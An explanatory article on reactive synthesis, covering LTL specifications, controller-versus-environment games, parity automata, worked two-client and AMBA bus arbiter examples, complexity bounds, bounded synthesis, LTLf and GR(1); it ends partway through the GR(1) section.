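# Reactive synthesis: building controllers from temporal logic specifications, and its limits for autonomous systems

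## What reactive synthesis is

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller from a logical description of how the controller must behave. An engineer writes the requirement as a formula. An algorithm then either builds a machine that meets the requirement whatever its surroundings do, or proves that no such machine exists. The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem for circuits in 1957, and researchers have since synthesized chip components, device drivers and robot controllers. But Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019) observed in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* that hardly anyone outside the scientific community used the tools.

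A reactive system keeps reading inputs and producing outputs without end. Finkbeiner's lecture notes, *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, give hardware circuits, communication protocols and embedded controllers as typical examples. A payroll program, by contrast, reads its data, computes and stops, so it can be judged by its final answer. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) objected that the classical theory of program correctness covered only programs that are meant to halt and ignored operating systems, for which halting is abnormal. An operating system has no final answer, so any statement of its correctness has to cover its entire, unending execution.

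The environment is everything that determines the controller's inputs, such as users, other programs, or the traffic in front of a car. In the basic theory, each input and output is a variable that is true or false at every clock step. The engineer decides in advance which variables are inputs and which are outputs. A run is an infinite sequence of steps, with a value for every variable at each step. A specification defines which runs are acceptable, and a controller is correct if every run it can produce, whatever the inputs, is acceptable.

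### A logic for endless runs

The usual language for specifications is linear temporal logic, or LTL. It takes the ordinary connectives (not, and, or, implies) and adds operators that refer to later steps of the run:

- G p, "always p", holds at a step if p holds then and at every later step. The lift never moves with its doors open.
- F p, "eventually p", holds if p holds now or at some later step. The parcel will arrive one day.
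- X p, "next p", holds if p holds at the following step. Press the switch now and the lamp is on at the next tick.
- p U q, "p until q", holds if q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that. The phone rings until somebody answers, and somebody does answer.

The operators nest. G(r → F g) means that every request r eventually gets a grant g, and GF p means that p holds infinitely often.

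Requirements like the rule about the lift's doors are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. If a run violates one, the violation occurs at a definite step and nothing later can repair it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite stretch of a run can refute it because the good event may still happen later. A useful specification generally needs both kinds, since a lift that never moves obeys the rule about doors but carries no one.

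### The game between controller and environment

Synthesis can be seen as an infinite game between the controller and its environment. At each step, the environment picks values for the inputs, then the controller picks values for the outputs. The controller wins if the resulting run satisfies the formula, and otherwise the environment wins. Büchi and Landweber (1967) set the game up in this form in *Solving Sequential Conditions by Finite State Strategies*. Treating the environment as an opponent means that the controller must cope with every input sequence, including the worst, but it doesn't imply that users or traffic are malicious.

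A strategy for the controller is a rule that picks the next output from the inputs seen so far. If I is the set of input variables and O the set of output variables, a strategy is a function from non-empty finite sequences of valuations of I to valuations of O. Its outputs therefore cannot depend on future inputs. Piterman (2022), in the lectures *Reactive Synthesis*, says the function must be causal and "cannot be clairvoyant". A specification is realizable if some strategy satisfies it for every sequence of inputs.

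A strategy in this sense might depend on an ever longer history, which no physical device could store. A Mealy machine stores only its current state, which is one of finitely many. On each input, the current state and that input determine the machine's output and its next state.

The order of moves within a step can determine whether a specification is realizable. For example, G(g ↔ r) requires the grant to equal the request at every step. A Mealy machine can satisfy it by reading r and copying the value to g. A Moore machine's output depends only on its state, so it must choose g before reading the current r, and the environment can then choose the opposite value. The documentation of Spot's *ltlfsynt*, a synthesis tool, warns that other tools may follow the other convention. The convention also varies in the literature, and Kress-Gazit and Torfah let the system move first.

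Büchi and Landweber proved that one player in these games always has a winning strategy that a finite-state machine can carry out, for a class of winning conditions that includes everything LTL can express. The two players cannot both have winning strategies, because playing those strategies against each other would produce a single run that both satisfies and violates the formula. It is harder to prove that at least one player has a winning strategy, and in some games outside this class neither player does.

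So whenever a specification is unrealizable, the environment has a counterstrategy, a strategy that defeats every controller. The counterstrategy can also be represented as a finite-state machine, which an engineer can inspect to find out why no controller satisfies the specification.

### Why a satisfiable formula may have no controller

Two short formulas, with request r as the input and grant g as the output, show what the game adds to ordinary logic.

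The specification G(r ↔ X g) is realizable. It requires a grant at the next step exactly when there is a request now. A controller needs one bit of memory to store the current value of r, which it outputs as g at the next step. As a Mealy machine, it has two states, "no grant due" and "grant due". The state determines the output, and the current request determines the next state. Either state can be the initial one because the formula does not constrain g at step 0.

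Swapping r and g gives G(g ↔ X r), which means there is a grant now exactly when there is a request at the next step. The table shows the values of g that each formula requires for one sample input.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request r | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| g under G(r ↔ X g) | free | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| g under G(g ↔ X r) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | depends on step 5 |

The second formula is satisfiable, for example by the run in which r and g are both true forever. Every input sequence has a matching output sequence, which is the same sequence moved one step earlier. But no controller can produce it, because each grant would depend on a request that the environment has not yet chosen. The environment's counterstrategy also needs one bit of memory. It remembers the last g and sets the next r to the opposite value, so the controller has lost by step 1.

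A specification is satisfiable if some input sequence and some output sequence together satisfy it, as if the system controlled both. It is realizable if the system can satisfy it by choosing only the outputs, one step at a time, whatever inputs come later. Requiring only that every input sequence have a good output sequence is too weak, as the second formula shows, because the outputs could then depend on future inputs. This also limits how simple an explanation of failure can be. Kress-Gazit and Torfah discuss countertraces, which are fixed input sequences that no output sequence can answer, and note that they do not always exist. G(g ↔ X r) has none, because the environment can win only by choosing its inputs in response to the system's outputs.

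A specification can be unrealizable because it requires foresight or, probably more often in practice, because it requires certain behavior from the environment. The extreme case is F a, where a is an input. Spot's *ltlsynt*, a tool for LTL synthesis, prints UNREALIZABLE for this formula because the controller cannot make a true. Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, describe this as the subtle danger of specifying part of the universe outside the implementor's control. They add that the problem is easy in principle to detect for safety properties, by looking for a sequence in which the environment causes the bad event, but much harder to detect for liveness properties.

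An example from Kress-Gazit and Torfah, cut down to one client, has a second input a that is true when the resource is available. The specification asks that every request eventually get a grant, and that there be no grant while a is false:

G(r → F g) ∧ G(¬a → ¬g)

Each half is reasonable, and the run in which r, a and g are always true satisfies both. But the environment wins by making one request and then holding a false for ever. The usual repair is to add an assumption, which is what the specification presumes of the environment; what it demands of the controller in return is a guarantee. Here the assumption GF a, that the resource becomes available again and again, is enough:

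GF a → (G(r → F g) ∧ G(¬a → ¬g))

Now a controller that copies a to g wins. The drawback of the implication is that the whole formula is true in any run where a stays false from some step on, whatever the controller does.

### Synthesis, verification and "correct by construction"

In verification, a model checker takes an existing machine and a formula, and either proves that every run of the machine satisfies the formula or returns a run that violates it. Synthesis takes only the formula and a division of its variables into inputs and outputs, and has to find a machine that satisfies the formula.

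Büchi and Landweber treated checking and synthesis as separate algorithmic problems and showed that checking gives a crude form of synthesis, in which one lists all finite-state machines and checks each. This search finds a correct machine if one exists but otherwise never ends. Their theorem guarantees that either the controller or the environment has a finite-state winning strategy, so a search that also lists machines for the environment always ends. The method is impractical, but it shows why the existence of finite-state counterstrategies matters, since finding one lets the algorithm answer "no".

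People who work on synthesis call its output "correct by construction", meaning that for every infinite sequence of inputs, the machine's run satisfies the formula. This guarantee is stronger than any that testing can provide, because it covers infinitely many situations. However, it covers only the requirements written in the formula, and it holds only for the environment as modelled.

The formula may fail to capture what the engineer wanted. For example, a machine that keeps g true forever, without reading r, satisfies G(r → F g). If the engineer wanted grants only in response to requests, the formula should have included that requirement, because the algorithm cannot detect its omission.

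In the model, the environment supplies one error-free set of true-or-false values per step and waits for the controller's answer. Abadi and colleagues note that real systems and environments do not take turns so strictly. If a sensor misses a request, the controller still satisfies the formula for the value of r it received, but the actual request may go unanswered. The synthesis program may also have bugs, so Spot has an option to check the finished controller against the negation of the formula.

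### From Church's problem to temporal logic

Church gave his talk at a summer institute on symbolic logic in 1957, and the text appeared as Church (1960), *Applications of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis*. He lectured on logic and automata again at the 1962 International Congress of Mathematicians, and that lecture appeared as Church (1963), *Logic, arithmetic, and automata*. As Thomas formulates it in *Church's Problem and a Tour through Automata Theory*, the problem is to find a finite-state machine that turns an infinite input sequence into an infinite output sequence so that the pair meets a given requirement. The requirement is a formula of monadic second-order logic, which can refer to individual moments and to sets of moments.

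Büchi and Landweber published their solution in a journal in 1969. Their algorithm could in principle decide whether a machine existed and construct one if it did. But the method first translates the formula into an automaton whose size can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials in the length of the formula. Finkbeiner quotes Larry Stockmeyer's prediction, in his 1974 thesis, that "any attempt to find an efficient algorithm for the problem is foredoomed".

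Pnueli introduced temporal logic in 1977 for verification, but it also reopened the question. He deliberately limited what it could express about timing and concentrated on what he called invariance (a property that holds throughout) and eventuality (one situation always leads to another). His example of a requirement for an operating system was that it respond to every request, which is G(r → F g) in today's notation.

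The first attempts to synthesize programs from temporal formulas, in the early 1980s, looked for a model that satisfied the formula. As Piterman notes in his short history, this approach ignored the adversary. It works when the system controls every variable, but it would have accepted G(g ↔ X r).

*On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) again treats the environment as an opponent and solves the problem for full LTL. The worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, which is far lower than for the older logic but still very high. Much of the later research has tried to avoid this worst case, for instance by restricting formulas to a fragment called GR(1). *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues) applies this fragment to digital hardware.

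## Two clients sharing one resource: from formula to controller

An arbiter is a circuit that decides which of several clients may use a shared resource, such as a communication bus. With two clients it has two inputs, the requests r1 and r2, and two outputs, the grants g1 and g2. The usual textbook specification is

G¬(g1 ∧ g2) ∧ G(r1 → F g1) ∧ G(r2 → F g2)

The condition on g1 and g2 is called mutual exclusion, which means the clients never hold the resource at the same time. The other two conditions, one for each client, are called response properties.

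This formula is small enough to take through the whole method by hand. In Finkbeiner's account, the method translates the formula into an automaton, makes the automaton deterministic, turns it into a game, solves the game and extracts the controller from the winning strategy.

### From the formula to an automaton

The automaton checks a run by reading it one step at a time, changing state at each step, and accepting or rejecting the run as a whole. Each step of the arbiter fixes four true-or-false values, so there are 16 possible steps. A Büchi automaton marks some of its states as accepting, and it accepts a run if it can pass through accepting states infinitely often. Acceptance is defined this way because the run never ends, so there is no last state to inspect.

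In the standard translation, each state stores the formulas that the rest of the run still has to satisfy. F g is true now if g is true now or if F g is true at the next step. So when r1 arrives without g1, the automaton stores F g1 until g1 arrives. This rule alone would allow g1 never to arrive, so the automaton also needs accepting states. For a single client, two states are enough, "waiting" and "not waiting", and only "not waiting" is accepting.

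With two clients, the automaton must check that each one is infinitely often not waiting, but it should not require both to be free at the same moment. If both make requests at every step, one of them is always waiting, even when the arbiter correctly serves them in turn. The automaton can watch one client at a time and switch to the other once the watched client has its grant.

| State | Clients waiting | Client watched |
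|---|---|---|
| N (initial) | none | none |
| W1 | 1 | 1 |
| W2 | 2 | 2 |
| B1 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| B2 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Dead | irrelevant, both grants were given at once | none |

After each step, a client is waiting if it was waiting before or made a request in that step, and got no grant in that step. If both start waiting together, the automaton watches client 1. Call a step good if it leaves nobody waiting, or if the client that was being watched is no longer waiting. The run satisfies the specification exactly when it contains infinitely many good steps. (The marks here are on steps instead of states, which keeps the table short.)

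This automaton is deterministic, meaning that the current state and step determine the next state. Many formulas give a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states and accepts a run if at least one of its paths is accepting. For example, the formula FG p requires that p hold forever from some step on. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton for it has a starting state that reads any step and an accepting state that reads only steps with p. It accepts a run if it can move to the accepting state at some step and stay there forever.

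No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy FG p. If one did, we could feed it steps with p until it reached an accepting state, which it must do because a run with p forever satisfies the formula. We could then feed it one step without p, followed by steps with p until it reached an accepting state again, and repeat this forever. The automaton would accept the resulting run, even though the run violates FG p because p fails infinitely often.

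Formulas of this kind are common in synthesis because they come with assumptions. For example, GF a → ψ is true whenever FG ¬a is.

### The parity condition

A game cannot use the nondeterministic automaton directly, because the right moment to jump depends on the rest of the run, including inputs the controller has not yet received. The automaton has to be deterministic, and a deterministic automaton for a formula such as FG p needs a more expressive acceptance condition than Büchi's.

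The parity condition gives every state, or every step, a natural number called its colour. The automaton accepts a run if the smallest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. Some sources, such as the theory blog Computational Complexity (2024), use the largest colour instead. A Büchi condition is the special case in which good steps have colour 0 and all others have colour 1.

With more colours, one state is enough for FG p. Steps where p is false get colour 1, and steps where p is true get colour 2. If p fails infinitely often, the smallest recurring colour is 1 and the automaton rejects. Otherwise it is 2 and the automaton accepts. The formula GF a → GF b also needs only one state. Steps with b get colour 0, steps with a but not b get colour 1, and steps with neither get colour 2. Colour 1 is the smallest recurring colour only if a recurs and b does not, which is the only case that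 violates the formula.

The arbiter's automaton needs only colours 0 and 1, with colour 1 for every step in the dead state.

### From the game to a controller

In a parity game, two players move a token around a finite graph forever. Each position belongs to one player, who picks the next position from those the graph allows. The colours along the way determine the winner.

For the arbiter, each of the six automaton states becomes a position where the environment chooses one of four inputs. Each choice leads to a position where the controller chooses one of four outputs, and the automaton then moves to its next state. So there are six positions for the environment and 24 for the controller.

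The solving algorithm works backwards, first finding the states from which the controller can force a step of colour 0 immediately. In W1 and B1 the controller can do this by granting to client 1, and in W2 and B2 by granting to client 2. In N it can't, because the environment may raise both requests, leaving one client waiting. The game then moves to W1 or W2, so from N the controller can force a step of colour 0 within two steps. The controller can never force one from the dead state.

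The algorithm then discards the dead state and repeats the calculation on the others, because after one step of colour 0 the controller must be able to force another. This time it removes none. The five remaining states form the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can force the specification to hold. The initial state N is among them, so the specification is realizable.

In every parity game, the winner has a strategy that depends only on the current position, so the controller needs no memory beyond the automaton's state. One such strategy grants the resource to the watched client. In state N, it grants the resource to whichever client requests it, with client 1 going first if both do. Each entry in the table gives the output and the next state.

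| State | No request | r1 only | r2 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | none, N | g1, N | g2, N | g1, W2 |
| W1 | g1, N | g1, N | g1, W2 | g1, W2 |
| W2 | g2, N | g2, W1 | g2, N | g2, W1 |

This is a Mealy machine with three states. It omits B1 and B2 because the strategy never reaches them. No client waits more than one step, although the specification allows any finite wait.

It isn't the smallest solution. Finkbeiner points out that an arbiter may also ignore its inputs and alternate:

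| State | Output for every input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A | g1 | B |
| B | g2 | A |

The two clients get grants at alternate steps, so every request is answered and the grants never coincide. A one-state Mealy machine cannot guarantee this because its output depends only on the current input. If both clients make requests at every step, the machine repeats the same output, and at least one client never gets a grant.

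### No grant without a request

The alternating machine grants the resource to clients even when they haven't requested it. An engineer who wants to rule this out can add G(g1 → r1) ∧ G(g2 → r2), which allows a grant only while the client is making a request.

Neither machine above satisfies the stronger specification. The alternating one fails at the first step without a request. The three-state one can fail after both clients have asked, because it grants to client 1 and then, one step later, to client 2, whose request may be gone by then.

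No controller satisfies it. The environment raises both requests at step 0, and mutual exclusion lets the controller serve at most one of them. From step 1 on, the environment keeps the unserved client's request low forever (or both requests, if the controller served neither). The specification still requires a grant for that client, but the new requirement forbids it. As a finite-state machine, this counterstrategy needs a starting state that raises both requests and one more state for each client whose request it might have to keep low.

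Unlike G(g ↔ X r), this specification also has a countertrace, in which the environment raises both requests once and then drops both permanently, regardless of the grants.

Dropping G(g1 → r1) while keeping G(g2 → r2) removes the countertrace, but still no controller can satisfy the specification. Every fixed input sequence now has a good output sequence. If r2 recurs forever, the outputs can grant client 2 the resource on some of those steps and client 1 on the rest. If r2 stops, they can grant client 2 its last request and serve client 1 afterwards. But identifying the last request requires future inputs, which a controller doesn't have. The environment can hold both requests high until the first step at which client 2 gets no grant, then keep r2 low forever, so that client 2's last request is never granted. If that step never comes, client 2 has the resource at every step and client 1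 never gets it.

The three kinds of requirement conflict only in combination. Without the new one, alternation works. Without mutual exclusion, the controller can copy each request to the matching grant, and without the response properties it can simply never grant anything. An engineer who wants to keep all of them has to restrict the environment instead. The counterstrategy shows where: it relies on clients that withdraw their requests before being served. The assumption

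G(r1 ∧ ¬g1 → X r1) ∧ G(r2 ∧ ¬g2 → X r2)

rules this out, since an unserved client has to keep its request high at the next step. (For specifications too large to repair by eye, there are algorithms that search for missing assumptions.) With this assumption, the specification is realizable again, by a machine that remembers whose turn it is.

| State | No request | r1 only | r2 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
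| Turn 1 | none, Turn 1 | g1, Turn 2 | g2, Turn 1 | g1, Turn 2 |
| Turn 2 | none, Turn 2 | g1, Turn 2 | g2, Turn 1 | g2, Turn 1 |

If both clients request the resource, one waits a single step. By assumption, its request is still there at the next step, when it has the turn. The environment can always keep this assumption, whatever the controller does, so no controller can win by forcing the environment to break it. But a badly built client can break it, and the proof then gives no guarantee for that client.

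### Two exponentials

The arbiter makes the method look cheap. In general its cost comes from two constructions, each of which can be exponential.

The translation from formula to nondeterministic automaton uses sets of subformulas as states. A formula of length n has about n subformulas, so the automaton may need about 2ⁿ states.

Making the automaton deterministic causes the second exponential blowup. For automata on finite words, the deterministic version tracks the set of states that the nondeterministic one could be in, and an automaton with m states has 2ᵐ such sets. For infinite runs, these sets don't hold enough information. For example, if p alternates between true and false in a run of the automaton for FG p, the set contains the accepting state after every step where p is true, and therefore infinitely often. But each path that jumped to that state ends at the next step, so no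 single path visits it more than once. Safra's 1988 construction also records which paths survive. It can produce about 2^(m log m) states, and Finkbeiner notes that Michel proved this growth unavoidable.

With all constants set to one, a formula of length 10 gives an automaton with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. There are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, sets of those states. Safra's construction multiplies the exponent by log₂ 1,024 = 10, which raises the total to about 10³⁰⁸². These are worst cases, and the arbiter needed only six states although its formula is longer than 10 symbols.

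Solving the game at the end adds comparatively little computation. When Finkbeiner wrote his notes, the known deterministic algorithms for parity games took time exponential in the number of colours or in the square root of the number of positions. Calude, Jain and colleagues then found an algorithm, described in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time*, whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of papers produced by an unreleased OpenAI model, lists quasipolynomial algorithms for parity, mean-payoff and stochastic games. However, a faster game solver is of limited help for synthesis from LTL if the game has 10³⁰⁸ positions.

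### Why the worst case is unavoidable

Pnueli and Rosner proved that no algorithm can avoid this doubly exponential growth in the worst case, by showing that LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. The class 2EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can decide in doubly exponential time, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Some problems in the class provably have no singly exponential algorithm, so LTL synthesis has none either. Unlike most hardness results, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

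The proof of such a lower bound encodes computations as specifications. It uses a computer with 2ⁿ memory cells, where two opposing players choose the computer's moves. Deciding whether one player can force the computer to accept takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. A specification of modest length can require a controller to simulate this game. The controller must repeatedly list the entire memory, one cell per step, each with its n-bit address. It chooses one player's moves, and the environment chooses the other's.

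The formula also has to ensure that each listing follows correctly from the one before. Corresponding cells are about 2ⁿ steps apart, and a formula with that many X operators would be exponentially long. So the environment gets an extra input that lets it challenge one cell, just after the controller has written it. The formula then checks only that cell, against the cells with the same and neighbouring addresses in the previous listing. It can find these cells by comparing n-bit addresses, which takes only a short formula. The controller writes each cell before it knows whether the environment will challenge it, so it has to write every cell correctly.

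Some specifications also force the controller itself to be enormous. Suppose that the environment shows an n-bit word b1…bn at every step and raises a further input q at most once. When q is true, the output g must be true exactly if the current word has appeared before:

G(q → X G¬q) → ( F(¬q ∧ F q ∧ ⋀ᵢ (bᵢ ↔ F(q ∧ bᵢ))) ↔ F(q ∧ g) )

The length of this formula grows linearly with n, but the controller has to store which words have appeared. There are 2ⁿ words and so 2^(2ⁿ) sets of words. Each set needs its own state, because for any two sets some question has different answers. For n = 10, that is again about 10³⁰⁸ states.

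The doubly exponential size applies to a machine that lists its states one by one. A circuit can instead store one bit for each possible word, which for n = 10 takes 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes of memory.

The lecture notes *Reactive Synthesis: Towards Output-Sensitive Algorithms* use the existence of such formulas to object to a common comparison, in which synthesis looks hopeless because model checking an LTL formula needs only polynomial space in the formula's length. A model checker receives the machine as part of its input, so the machine's size is counted separately from the formula's. A synthesis algorithm has to produce the machine, but its complexity is usually measured against the length of the formula alone. The objection is fair, though it doesn't help someone whose specification has a small controller that the algorithm still can't find in time.

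### How current tools avoid building everything

The best-performing LTL tools no longer use Safra's construction. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop et al., 2026) describes the normal form that has replaced it. This form sorts runs by which subformulas hold infinitely often and which eventually hold for ever. Once these are fixed, a deeply nested formula simplifies into pieces that each have a deterministic automaton with a simple acceptance condition, and the tool combines the pieces.

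There can be 2ⁿ pieces, each with an automaton of doubly exponential size, but combining them does not add a third exponential. Multiplying 2ⁿ numbers of size 2 to the power 2ⁿ adds their exponents, giving 2 to the power 2²ⁿ, which is still doubly exponential.

*SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) presents a tool that tries to avoid building most of this automaton. The tool builds some states, tests whether they are enough to decide the game, and builds more if they aren't. Each state has a label made of LTL formulas that describes what the run still has to satisfy, and a machine-learning model uses these labels to predict which moves are likely to win. A wrong prediction slows the tool down but can't make its answer wrong, because the game solver still has to find a winning strategy. In the arbiter's game, such a tool could leave out B1 and B2 if it tried the right grants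 first.

The new version also returns the environment's strategy when a formula is unrealizable, and it is designed to produce small controllers. Its game solver often finds several winning outputs for the same situation. For example, when both clients request the resource in state N, granting either one wins. The tool keeps all of these options while it merges states, then picks one.

### Searching for a small controller

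Bounded synthesis searches for a controller with at most k states that satisfies the formula, starting with a small k and raising it after each failure. The hope is that useful specifications have small controllers, as the arbiter specification does, even though the theoretical bound on controller size is very large.

The method avoids building a deterministic automaton by translating the negation of the specification into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which is at most exponentially larger than the specification. For the arbiter, Finkbeiner gives an automaton with four states. When client 1 makes a request and gets no grant, the automaton can move from its starting state to a state "client 1 is never served" and stay there as long as g1 is false. A similar state exists for client 2, and the fourth state is reached when both grants occur together. All states except the starting state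 are accepting. Since the automaton accepts executions that violate the specification, a controller is correct if none of its executions has a path through the automaton that visits accepting states infinitely often.

To test this for a given machine, the method pairs each machine state with each automaton state that can occur alongside it and gives each pair a number. The number may not decrease along any transition, and it must increase whenever the transition enters one of the error automaton's accepting states. Such a numbering exists only if no loop passes through an accepting state, because following such a loop back to its start would require the starting number to be greater than itself.

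The alternating machine passes. In state A it grants to client 1, so a request from client 2 can start a path into the waiting state "client 2 is never served". The machine then moves to state B and grants to client 2, which ends the path. The same holds with the clients swapped, so the numbers 0 for the starting state and 1 for the two waiting states suffice. A one-state machine fails because one of the waiting states can repeat forever when both clients keep asking.

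Bounded synthesis has to find the machine as well as the numbers, so the machine's transitions and outputs are also unknowns. A machine with two states and four inputs has eight table entries. Each entry combines one of four outputs with one of two next states, so there are 8⁸, or about 17 million, possible machines. A constraint solver looks for a solution without trying each one individually. For the arbiter, it finds no machine at k = 1 but finds one at k = 2.

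If the specification is unrealizable, the search may have to continue until k reaches a doubly exponential bound, so it helps to search for a small counterstrategy at the same time. For the arbiter that must not grant without a request, this second search would soon find an environment that raises both requests once and then drops them.

*Towards Output-Sensitive Algorithms* adds a limit on the number of loops in the machine, because even a small machine can have exponentially many and be hard for a person to follow. In 2025, *Bounded Synthesis of Synchronized Distributed Models from Lightweight Specifications* applied the bound on states to systems of several processes. Each process has its own specification and at most k states, and together the processes must satisfy a global formula. The basic algorithm picks a candidate for each process, sends the combination to a model checker, and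 tries other candidates if the check fails. On its own, this algorithm can handle only small problems. SemML 2.0 instead solves the game first, then uses constraint solving to shrink the resulting correct machine.

### Specifications for runs that end

Many tasks end, such as a robot delivering a parcel, so their requirements need only cover a finite run. LTL over finite runs, or LTLf, has the same operators as LTL, but "always" means until the last step and "eventually" means by the last step. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) defines the controller's task as reaching a point where the run so far satisfies the formula.

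These are ordinary finite automata, which accept a finite word if reading it ends in a final state. The subset construction is enough to make them deterministic, and an efficient algorithm then reduces each one to a unique smallest version. No comparable procedure exists for general automata on infinite runs. The game is also simpler because the controller only has to reach a final state once. The solver starts from the final states and repeatedly adds states from which the controller can force the run into the set built so far.

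LTLf synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same worst-case complexity as LTL synthesis, and the deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. But De Giacomo and colleagues point out that this growth is rare in practice.

LTLf cannot replace LTL for a system that has to keep running. Even the original arbiter specification is unrealizable when interpreted over finite runs. The environment can make both requests at every step. Whichever step is last then contains two requests that must both be granted in that step, but mutual exclusion allows only one grant.

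Recent work on LTLf has mostly tried to avoid building large automata. In *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) consider specifications made of many small formulas joined by "and". Older tools either build and minimize the small automata and combine them before the game starts, or build one automaton piece by piece during the game. Neither approach is always better. The new framework combines the small automata while it solves the game, pruning them before or during the combination, and it solved a notable number of problems that other solvers couldn't.

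De Giacomo and colleagues study an agent that receives a new goal while still pursuing an old one. Starting again with both goals would be wrong, because part of the old one may already be done. Their algorithm keeps the old goal's automaton, moves its starting point to the state the run has reached, combines it with an automaton for the new goal, and solves the resulting game. One could instead rewrite the old goal as a formula for what remains of it. That formula can grow exponentially, though its smallest automaton is never larger than the original goal's. In their experiments, rebuilding the automaton from the rewritten formula at each new goal was too slow to be competitive.

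The simpler automata are also being used again in synthesis for infinite runs. Weinhuber and colleagues translate LTL into a logic called LTLf+, whose formulas describe the finite beginnings of an infinite run. An LTLf+ formula can require an LTLf formula to hold for some beginning, for every beginning, for infinitely many, or for all but finitely many. In this form, the arbiter's mutual exclusion must hold for every beginning. Each response property G(ri → F gi) must hold for infinitely many beginnings, which means that client i is infinitely often not waiting. The two response properties must remain separate statements because, under constant requests, no beginning satisfies both.

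Earlier work had shown only that every LTL formula has an equivalent in LTLf+. Weinhuber and colleagues give a procedure for finding one. Translating LTL to an automaton through LTLf+ remains doubly exponential, but it lets a tool minimize the automata for the finite parts before combining them.

*Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) handles endless runs by restricting the formulas instead, to obligations, which are combinations of safety requirements and requirements that something happen at least once. Obligations have deterministic automata in which every loop is either entirely accepting or entirely rejecting, and a program can minimize these almost as easily as automata on finite words. At least 262 of the 959 distinct formulas in the synthesis competition's collection were obligations. The arbiter's formula is not an obligation. Mutual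 exclusion alone would qualify, but the response property requires a response after every request, so something must happen again and again.

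## The arbiter of an ARM bus: a cheaper fragment of the logic

The components of a chip, such as processor cores and memory, exchange data over a shared bus, and an arbiter decides which component may use it. Bloem and colleagues synthesized an arbiter for the Advanced High-performance Bus (AHB), a standard that the chip designer ARM publishes as part of its AMBA family of protocols. They describe this case study, together with one on a buffer from an IBM tutorial, as the first on realistic industrial designs. Earlier work had dealt with toy examples such as lifts and traffic lights. To handle these larger designs, they restricted their specifications to GR(1), a fragment of LTL that needs neither of the two exponential translations that make synthesis from full LTL so computationally demanding.

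### What the bus does

Up to 16 masters, such as processor cores, start transfers, and up to 16 slaves, such as memories, respond to them. One master owns the bus at a time. It may use the bus for a single transfer, a burst of four, or a burst of unspecified length. It may also request locked access, which the arbiter must not interrupt. A slave that needs more time lowers the signal HREADY, and the bus cannot pass to another master until HREADY is high again.

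In an example from Bloem and colleagues, masters 1 and 2 both request the bus at step 1, and master 1 also requests a lock. The arbiter grants master 1 the bus at step 2, and a burst of four transfers starts at step 3. The last transfer starts at step 6, so the arbiter switches the grant to master 2. But the slave isn't ready, so the last transfer takes longer than planned and master 2 doesn't get the bus until step 8.

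The specification has four assumptions and eleven guarantees. Here are two of the assumptions and three of the guarantees:

| Kind | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The slave is ready again and again. | GF HREADY |
| Assumption | During a locked burst of unannounced length, the owner eventually drops its request. | G((HMASTLOCK ∧ HBURST = INCR) → X F ¬HBUSREQ[HMASTER]) |
| Guarantee | No access starts right after a step in which the slave was not ready. | G(¬HREADY → X ¬START) |
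| Guarantee | If the slave is ready, the master with the grant owns the bus at the next step. | G(HREADY → (HGRANT[i] ↔ X(HMASTER = i))) for each master i |
| Guarantee | No master requests the bus forever without getting it. | GF(¬HBUSREQ[i] ∨ HMASTER = i) for each master i |

HBUSREQ[i] and HGRANT[i] are master i's request and grant signals, and HMASTER is the number of the master that currently owns the bus. HMASTLOCK is true during a locked access, and INCR stands for a burst whose length is not announced in advance. Without the two assumptions, no arbiter could satisfy the last guarantee, because a slave that is never ready or an owner that never releases the bus would block it forever.

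The last guarantee is weaker than the response property G(r → F g), because the arbiter need not grant the bus to a master that withdraws its request. This avoids a conflict with another guarantee, which forbids grants without a request, except to master 0, which gets the bus when no master requests it. The same prohibition made the arbiter with two clients unrealizable. The repair there was to assume that clients maintain their requests, whereas the bus specification weakens the guarantee.

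### The GR(1) fragment

GR(1) is short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification contains three kinds of condition, for the environment and for the controller alike:

- Initial conditions are formulas without temporal operators that describe the first step.
- Safety conditions have the form G ψ, where ψ relates the values at one step to the values at the next. The environment's may mention the next inputs but not the next outputs, because the environment moves first.
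- Recurrence conditions have the form GF p, where p describes a single step.

The recurrence conditions together form the winning condition of the game:

(GF p1 ∧ … ∧ GF pm) → (GF q1 ∧ … ∧ GF qn)

If every p recurs, then every q must recur too. The initial conditions determine where the game can start, and the safety conditions determine which moves are legal. A position in the game consists of a value for every variable, so the algorithm doesn't have to build an automaton from the formula first.

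Many useful requirements don't have one of these forms, and they need extra variables that serve as memory. For G(r → F g), one bit w is enough, which is true while a request is unanswered. In logical terms, w is the past formula ¬g S (r ∧ ¬g). The operator S means "since": p S q holds at a step if q held then or earlier, and p has held at every step after that. The response property becomes

GF ¬(¬g S (r ∧ ¬g))

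which requires infinitely many steps with no request outstanding. A safety condition keeps w up to date:

G(X w ↔ ((w ∨ X r) ∧ X ¬g))

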